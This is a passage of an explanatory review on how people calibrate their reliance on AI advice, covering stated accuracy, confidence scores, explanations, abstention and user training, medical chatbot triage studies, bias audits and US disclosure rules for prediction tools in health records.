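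Boyd and colleagues found that people agreed with the more accurate AI about six percentage points more often, whatever accuracy figure they were given. They conclude that people can sense an AI's true accuracy, but most of that difference could arise even if people ignored the AI's advice. People working alone were right about 56% of the time. At that rate, someone who ignored the advice would agree with a 90% accurate AI on about 55% of images and with a 60% accurate one on about 51%, because a person who is right more than half the time will agree more often with a more accurate AI.

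Showing users any accuracy figure, even a very poor one, may increase their trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive text with a model's help. They trusted the model more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than when they saw no figure. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

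*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that stating a system's accuracy had no significant effect on users' reliance on it in a loan prediction task. Analogies meant to make the figure easier to understand didn't help either.

Knowing a system's average accuracy can still help users indirectly by making them check its answers. This seems to have happened with Vicente and Matute's students, who could see the right answer once they looked.

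### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. Some models combine the predictions of many decision trees and base the score on how strongly the trees favour the same answer. Since the score varies from case to case, it could help users decide which advice to follow.

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores in a task where people predicted other people's incomes. Participants trusted the AI more when its score was above 80% and doubted it when the score was below 60%. But Cau and Spano report that the scores didn't make people's final predictions more accurate.

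People can respond sensibly to a program's confidence score and still gain little from it. Suppose a program is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, and a doctor alone is right about 55% of the time on the same cases. She should still follow the program, unless she has other evidence about the patient. A low score means that the program may be wrong, but overriding it helps only if she is more accurate than the program on those cases.

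A confidence score can also be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

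On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched its accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. After seeing the AI's advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only two points on seven others where the label was misleading. People more often gave up right answers when the AI's wrong answer was labelled high confidence, and they usually kept wrong answers when its right answer was labelled low confidence.

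Fregosi and colleagues call these labels "well calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration describes a whole set of scores. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. One in five of those answers is still wrong, so even a well-calibrated system makes confident mistakes. The experiment shows how much harm such mistakes can do, but it can't show whether people would have done better without labels, because everyone saw them. The misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles from the helpful ones, and everyone got the puzzles in the same order.

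A well-calibrated score isn't always useful. A program that is right 80% of the time and scores every answer at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the score only repeats its average accuracy.

Scores can also be well calibrated overall but too high for one group. Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients' results a score of 80%, and 800 of those results are right. If the program is right for 738 of the 900 lighter-skinned patients (82%) and 62 of the 100 darker-skinned patients (62%), the score is slightly too low for the first group and much too high for the second. A dermatologist who relied on the score would trust the program too much for darker-skinned patients, whose results are wrong more often.

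### Telling users where the system fails

Users may do better if they know which kinds of case a system gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested this with 225 people in three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Descriptions of the AI's behavior could raise accuracy, but people didn't consistently override the AI where it was weak.

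The warning has to be about something users can recognise in a particular case. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to rate 15 outputs of a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Some participants saw no examples beforehand. Others saw examples in which the program was confident, examples in which it was unsure, or both. One group that saw both was also told of a limitation that users couldn't recognise in a particular case: rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly could change the output a lot.

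Only this last group's ratings of individual outputs differed reliably from those of people who had seen no examples. Knowing that a program is fragile may justify trusting it less overall, but it doesn't show which patients the program is likely to be wrong about. Participants made no diagnoses of their own, so the study measured trust ratings, not reliance.

Trust ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since participants didn't learn the correct diagnoses. The particular cases participants saw explained only about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in individual outputs departed from the program's performance. Ventura and colleagues suggest, based on the 31%, that people noticed how well the program did on the cases they saw. But the program's performance differed between the sets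 of cases, so the departures would differ even if everyone's trust were the same.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of telling users a model's average accuracy with that of telling them its accuracy on similar cases. In the study, 272 American adults predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other four received advice from a model that was right about 32 of the 40 people, and each group saw different information with the advice.

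| What people saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| The model's answer only | 79.0% |
| Its answer, after learning that it was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues produced the figures in the last row by training a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into small groups by characteristics such as education and working hours, and participants saw how often the model was right about people in the same group.

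Only people who saw the model's confidence scores or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than people who got no advice. The next table gives each group's odds of following the model, relative to people who saw only its answer. For four of the model's eight mistakes, its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were below 80%, which gave users some warning, but for the other four both were misleadingly high.

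| Information | Model right | Model wrong, low figure | Model wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure seems to have made people rely on the model more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, though the increases for wrong answers could be due to chance. The other figures made people follow more right answers and fewer of the wrong ones that came with a warning. But when a figure was misleadingly high, people followed the wrong answer more often than they would have with no figure.

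Nobody has run a trial of group accuracy figures with clinicians, and this study comes closest. It suggests that accuracy figures for similar cases can change users' reliance on a system in the cases where it should change. But participants' final accuracy was only two percentage points higher than with the overall figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also learned the correct answer after every decision. A decision tree defined the groups, so they weren't ones a clinician would recognise, such as older women or patients with dark skin. The tree predicted the model's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, so better group figures might have helped more.

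### Explaining the answer

Many systems show users a reason for each answer, in the hope that a wrong answer will come with a reason that looks wrong. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of an X-ray did little to help clinicians notice that a model was biased.

Seeing how a whole model works doesn't necessarily help users spot its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people shown a simple model whose workings they could follow were better at working out what it would predict but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that a model's accuracy affected trust more than how faithfully the explanations reflected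 the model's reasoning.

Language models can now write fluent explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these in skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title. The researchers ran separate experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians. Everyone judged 12 photographs, with and without an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

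The lay people each had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of the 12. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
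| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes in accuracy are also changes in agreement with the AI. Written explanations raised agreement by 13.4 points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong, so they made people trust the AI more without helping them notice its mistakes. People may have had more room to change their answers when the AI was wrong, since they more often disagreed with it at first. But explanations that exposed errors should have reduced agreement with wrong predictions compared with showing the prediction alone, and these increased it by another 6.5 points.

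Lay people still had the highest overall accuracy with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. They would do harm if the AI's accuracy was lower than that, either overall or for a particular group of patients. This calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, though calling a melanoma harmless is much worse than the reverse.

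The AI's explanations sounded plausible even when its prediction was wrong. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. This may be accurate, but it doesn't settle the diagnosis. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

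The physicians had a harder task, naming up to three diagnoses from 445 skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right for 11.5% of images without help and about 33% with help. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protects them. However, the physicians were already right only about one time in nine, so wrong advice couldn't have lowered their accuracy as much as it lowered lay people's. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. Because the task was the same, this is better evidence that expertise matters.

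The physicians may also have been too cautious. They would have been right more than twice as often if they had always put the AI's answer first. They did often include it somewhere in their lists, which contained the right diagnosis about 60% of the time with help, up from 16%.

Written explanations may have helped physicians in a different way, by bringing their confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask for a biopsy or a second opinion, even if the explanation hasn't improved her diagnosis.

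Half the images showed dark skin, and the researchers had trained the AI for the lay study to be about equally accurate for light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in lay people's accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.7. The physicians' gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Both results are uncertain because Xu and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the reductions, and the physicians' gap before they saw the advice could itself have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Groh and colleagues, whose less accurate AI widened the gap among primary-care physicians.

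These results also depend on GPT-4V, which is now several generations old, and on a prompt that may have made the model's tone more confident. Newer models may describe images more accurately, but they may also give more persuasive explanations for wrong predictions.

Counterfactual explanations may work better. They describe what would have to be different about a case, such as a loan application, for the AI to change its decision. In Cau and Spano's experiment with 288 people deciding on loans, participants found these explanations harder to understand, but they made more accurate decisions with them and relied on the AI more when it was right. The explanations show which facts the AI's decision depended on, so a user who knows that one of those facts is wrong or irrelevant has a reason to reject the advice.

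### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Asking them to commit to their own answer beforehand gives them something to compare with the AI's answer.

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions in a task where people replaced ingredients to lower a meal's carbohydrates. According to Ventura and colleagues, one of these functions, making people decide before seeing the AI's advice, reduced overreliance and could improve how well people and AI perform together. Cau and Spano report that people who enjoy hard thinking did better in this experiment than those who don't, even though they trusted and liked the forcing functions less than ordinary explanations.

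Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half decided alone and then saw the advice. The others saw it first, then reconsidered their answers after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same with either order, among both lay people and physicians.

Columbia DBMI's article about the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nonetheless reports that physicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the advice first. The evidence for this is thin. The largest rise in the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. But the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so 19 points is about four people.

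The measure of deference is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Lay people saw only two such images, so someone who ignored the AI and had a 50% chance of being right on each would still have a 25% chance of counting as deferential. Xu and colleagues also found that deferential people were less accurate without the AI, but this could be partly because less accurate people are more likely to get both images wrong.

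Deciding first can also make people stick to wrong answers, as Küper's dermatologists usually did. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Xu's co-authors, wants AI to catch subtle signs of disease that users miss. Zewe suggests asking for the user's diagnosis and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider. A doctor could then add a possibility without admitting a mistake.

Another approach is to ask doctors whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. They gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in ten of the cases. Half the physicians also had to judge whether it did, and they were right 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their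 own diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for physicians who weren't asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

Physicians who correctly judged whether the AI's list included the right diagnosis were much more likely to make the right diagnosis themselves. But a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily check whether it is on the list, so this doesn't show that thinking about the AI's reliability improved anyone's diagnosis. Asking physicians to judge the list gave them a reason to doubt it but no new information about it.

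### Systems that abstain

A system can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong, which engineers call selective prediction. In a simple version, the system scores each case from zero to one. It answers if the score is close to either end, and leaves the case to a person if the score falls within a range where people tend to do better than the system.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model to sort photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal. The model abstained on about 1% of the photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it sorted and would have been right on only 57.7% of the others. The researchers estimated that having people sort only the photographs it abstained on would reduce human work from about 302 hours a month to three at most.

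They then asked 198 people to judge 80 photographs on which the model had abstained, chosen so that its withheld prediction was right for exactly half. With each photograph, participants learned that the model had abstained, saw its prediction, saw both, or saw neither.

People did best when they were told only that the model had abstained. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they were told neither that nor the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Seeing the prediction made people less accurate on average. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

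The wrong predictions did more harm because people also did worse on the photographs that the model got wrong. Without its predictions, people were right about 66% of the time on the photographs that the model got right, so they already agreed with most of its right answers. They were right about half the time on the photographs that it got wrong, so they had little reason to reject its predictions.

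Bondi and colleagues warn that these results may not apply to other tasks or to experts. In medicine, a program that abstains when it is unsure also can't protect patients it is confidently wrong about. If it is overconfident about darker skin, it will abstain too rarely on those patients. If its confidence is well calibrated, it will abstain on more of them. This would prevent bad advice, but it would leave those patients to doctors who may also be less accurate on darker skin, without good advice from the program.

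### Training users

Training might teach people what a system's mistakes look like. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people received a tutorial on the features a model uses to recognise deceptive reviews. Many found it useful but couldn't understand why a given word was a sign of deception, which makes it hard to judge when the word is misleading. People trusted the model's right predictions more than its wrong ones, but neither guidelines nor a statement of its accuracy significantly changed how much they trusted it overall.

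Practice with a system's known errors looks more promising, but good tests of it are scarce. Bansal's workers learned to recognize when Marvin would fail, provided its mistakes followed a simple pattern and they got feedback after every round. A hospital could give new users a set of past cases that includes the program's typical mistakes, and show them the correct diagnosis after each one. Xu and colleagues found that their AI did better than people on subtle signs of disease but struggled with unusual symptoms and unexpected features in the image. A doctor could learn to look for those symptoms and features. Twenty cases from a small group of patients would also teach her more about that group than months of ordinary practice, as long as the hospital chose cases that reflect how often the program is wrong.

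### Which remedies improve judgement, and which only change trust

The remedies that helped people tell right advice from wrong gave them information that differed from case to case.

| Remedy | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| Stated average accuracy | Raises reliance on right and wrong advice, or has no effect |
| Confidence scores and accuracy for similar cases | Improve judgement of the advice, except where the figure is misleading |
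| Written explanations for lay people | Raise reliance on right and wrong advice |
| Deciding first | Can reduce overreliance, but may also make people reject right advice |
| Abstaining | Removes unreliable advice, if the system recognises it |

Raising clinicians' overall trust in a system can help, since many follow good advice too rarely. But a remedy that only raises trust will also make them trust the system more on patients it often gets wrong.

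Accuracy figures for each patient group would help users judge answers better than an average would, but not as well as a good confidence score. They can show a dermatologist that her program is weaker on darker skin, but not which of its answers about darker-skinned patients are wrong. A confidence score can help her tell the right answers from the wrong ones only if it is accurate for darker-skinned patients too. Developers could check this by calculating how often answers with a given score are right in each group, and then lower any scores that are too high. They would need enough patients from each group, which is also why accuracy is hard to measure by group.

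## How can people judge a chatbot's medical advice?

A hospital can test a lesion classifier on its own past cases and show its dermatologists how often it was right. Someone at home who asks ChatGPT whether a chest pain needs a doctor has no such figures and usually lacks the training to judge the answer.

A poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). A second KFF poll, from June 2026, found that 29% used AI for this at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports that 56% of these users were confident they could tell true information from false. *CARE-Bench* (2026) notes that for 41% of users, a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor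 or other provider. A wrong answer at that point may keep the patient from seeing anyone who would notice the mistake.

In 2025 Eichenberger and colleagues described a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) infers from the timeline that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One case can't show how common such harm is. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses but is poisonous to eat, so an answer that is right for one purpose can be dangerous for another.

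### Why a chatbot is harder to judge than a single-purpose program

A lesion classifier has one task, and its developer can count how often it fails. A chatbot answers questions about rashes, drug doses and blood tests, with a different error rate for each. Its accuracy can vary widely even within one narrow task.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Doctors had agreed on a single right answer for half of the cases.

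| Right advice | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% |

The 66% average is a poor guide to accuracy in any of the four rows. Users can't look up the row for their own case, because they are trying to find out which row it belongs in. Accuracy is probably below the average for users at home, since ChatGPT Health was right 78% of the time when the case included findings such as laboratory results, but 55% when it gave only symptoms and history.

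The 48% comes from only four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care in 128 answers about a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as strokes.

A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user asks the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergencies to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording and whether the model had to choose one of four letters or could answer freely.

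| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated below emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |

Part of this variation comes from the scoring. Every free-text answer scored as a miss in patient-style wording still recommended prompt care. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to test blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't test. That advice may be dangerous for someone who stops reading at "be seen today", though it may be safe for someone who follows all of it. A doctor who reviewed the study also disagreed that the asthma case clearly called for the emergency department.

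Free text can also make the advice look more urgent. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care only four times in 25.

Mentioning other people's opinions can also change a chatbot's advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health that friends or relatives thought the symptoms were minor, its advice on borderline cases shifted 13% of the time, compared with 3% without the remark. Most of the shifted answers were still medically acceptable.

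What users learn about a chatbot soon goes out of date. The best trial of chatbots with members of the public used models from 2024, including GPT-4o. By October 2026, the free versions of the two most popular assistants ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026). Experience with one company's chatbot also may not apply to another's. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 answers each about high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in four and Grok 4.1 in 11.

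Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

### What users think a chatbot knows

A language model's internal calculations contain better information than this about whether an answer is right. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, but users see only the text.

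*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with what users believed. In the two main experiments, 301 American adults each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

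To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated

expected calibration error = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|,

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. For example, if people are 90% sure of half the answers and 70% sure of the rest, and 60% are right in both halves, the error is 20 percentage points. The error was much larger for users' estimates than for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users thought the models were more accurate than they were.

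Users were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Users' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted answers with long explanations more but were no better at telling which were right, much like the lay people who read an AI's written explanations of skin lesions. They also trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, users' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing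 right answers from wrong ones.

This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording in this way. The adjusted wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. In those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. A patient can call a doctor, so knowing that an answer is doubtful may be more useful in medicine than it was in those experiments.

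The models were old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. But newer work suggests that even if models worded their answers honestly, many mistakes would remain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed studies of factual questions and found that models are typically more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

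### What happened when the public used chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

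The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to about 47% of cases if chatbot users named one in a third of theirs. All four groups chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases.

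Accuracy in naming a condition fell by around 26 percentage points because the right condition wasn't suggested in the conversation, and by at least another 34 because participants didn't pass on a correct suggestion. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for missing information, but these chatbots often didn't get that information.

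Only the second loss concerns trust. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Part of this loss may come from the scoring, though, because naming one relevant condition was enough, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

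The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could tell from their own conversation that a small change of wording would reverse the answer. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another tested the chatbot's suggestions against information they had held back, which is a better method.

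These results may not apply to newer models, which may ask better questions. Participants also had no real symptoms to describe and nothing at stake. Even so, the models' higher scores when working alone don't show that the models would help the public, just as access to GPT-4 helped physicians little despite its high score.

### Does the advice depend on who is asking?

To test whether a chatbot's advice depends on who the patient is, researchers change one detail about the patient and keep the symptoms the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, adds a single phrase to a case, such as one stating that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. If the advice changes more often than it does when researchers resubmit the original case, the phrase is causing the extra changes.

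*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They were also more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients described as having high incomes. The same patterns appeared in all nine models.

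Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patients' race, sex or barriers such as lack of insurance on ChatGPT Health's advice. It recommended too little care for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the true difference could plausibly be from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them. In one ketoacidosis case, it underestimated the urgency in four of eight versions with a Black patient and one of eight with a white patient, a difference that chance could also easily produce.

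The way people write can also reveal something about them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med in 2025. They added typos, extra spaces, or anxious or colourful language to patients' messages, or changed the patient's gender. On average, these changes altered the advice on managing at home in about 7% to 9% of cases. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

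MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the 7% to 9% as a rise in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figures for shifts towards less care are lower. Colourful language changed this advice in 12.9% of cases and moved it towards less care in 6.5%. Typos changed it in 7.0% of cases and moved it towards less care in 1.0%, a shift that could be due to chance.

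A newer study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians and found that the models mostly err towards too much care. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Rewriting the messages in colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting tended to make this worse. The earlier study found errors in the opposite direction, perhaps because it used different models and cases, so users can't rely on a simple correction such as always seeking a little more care than the chatbot advises.

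Rewriting a message can change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. Accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma. This is good evidence that models react to changes that doctors consider unimportant. It can't show how much steadier doctors are in general, because the researchers selected cases where the doctors had been steady.

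None of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. The older results are a reason to check newer models, but they don't measure how accurate those models are.

Even a model that passed all these tests could be less accurate for some groups. Suppose a chatbot treats a rash as less worrying if it isn't red. Changing the patient's stated race wouldn't change the advice, but the chatbot would miss more inflammation on dark skin, where redness is harder to see. To find such gaps, researchers have to compare the chatbot's advice with the right diagnosis for real patients from each group.

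### What developers publish

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own test of health answers, which includes emergency triage. The 2025 HealthBench paper gives scores by theme, such as emergency referrals, and by quality, such as accuracy and completeness, but not by the patient's sex, age or race. Each score is the share of available points that answers earned under criteria written by doctors, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of answers are right.

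Accuracy figures broken down by group would still describe only the test conversations. Bean and colleagues found that models could score above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using them got that scenario right. They also had language models play the patients in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

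### What a user can check

The Oxford trial suggests that it helps to describe all the symptoms at the start, including any that seem unimportant, and to answer the chatbot's questions. Users can also start a new conversation and ask again in different words. If the advice changes, they have good reason to doubt it, but consistent advice may still be wrong. ChatGPT Health gave the same answer, which was wrong by the doctors' standard, in 15 of 16 versions of the asthma case that listed only symptoms.

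Advice to seek emergency care deserves more weight than reassurance. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients who could safely stay at home to the emergency department, but it missed some real emergencies. The more emergencies a chatbot misses, the less weight its reassurance deserves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got miss rates from 17% to 50% from the same models on the same four cases. Suppose one in 100 people who ask about a symptom has an emergency, and the chatbot never raises a false alarm. If it misses 50% of emergencies, its reassurance lowers the chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. If it misses 17%, its reassurance lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is 300 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital should go whenever the chance is above about 0.3%. They should therefore accept reassurance from a chatbot that misses 17% of emergencies,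 but not from one that misses 50%.

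## What does the law require developers to tell users?

A doctor can look up a program's accuracy for a group of patients only if someone publishes it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard way to publish it. A model card is a short document that states who built a model, what it is for, what data the developer used to train and test it, and how well it performs for different groups of people.

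The main recommendation of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is that developers report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. One example is a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card gives error rates for men and women, older and younger people, and the four combinations. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often about older men than about any other group.

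Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. Writing one was also voluntary. The United States later required a similar document for some medical software, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### The American label for prediction tools

American hospitals' electronic health records often come with prediction tools, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification program for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it, according to the agency (ASTP/ONC, 2025).

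Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each prediction tool supplied with it. Some are simple facts, such as who funded the tool's development. Others concern the tool's validity (how well its predictions match what happens) and its fairness between groups of patients.

| Subject | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
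| Training data | Which patients it included and how well they represented different demographic groups |
| Development | How the developer tried to make the tool fair and reduce bias |
| Outside testing | Who tested the tool on other data, in what setting and on which patients |
| Performance | Measures of validity and fairness, on the developer's test data and on outside data |
| Monitoring | How often someone checks validity and fairness, and any local results |
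| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems with validity or fairness |

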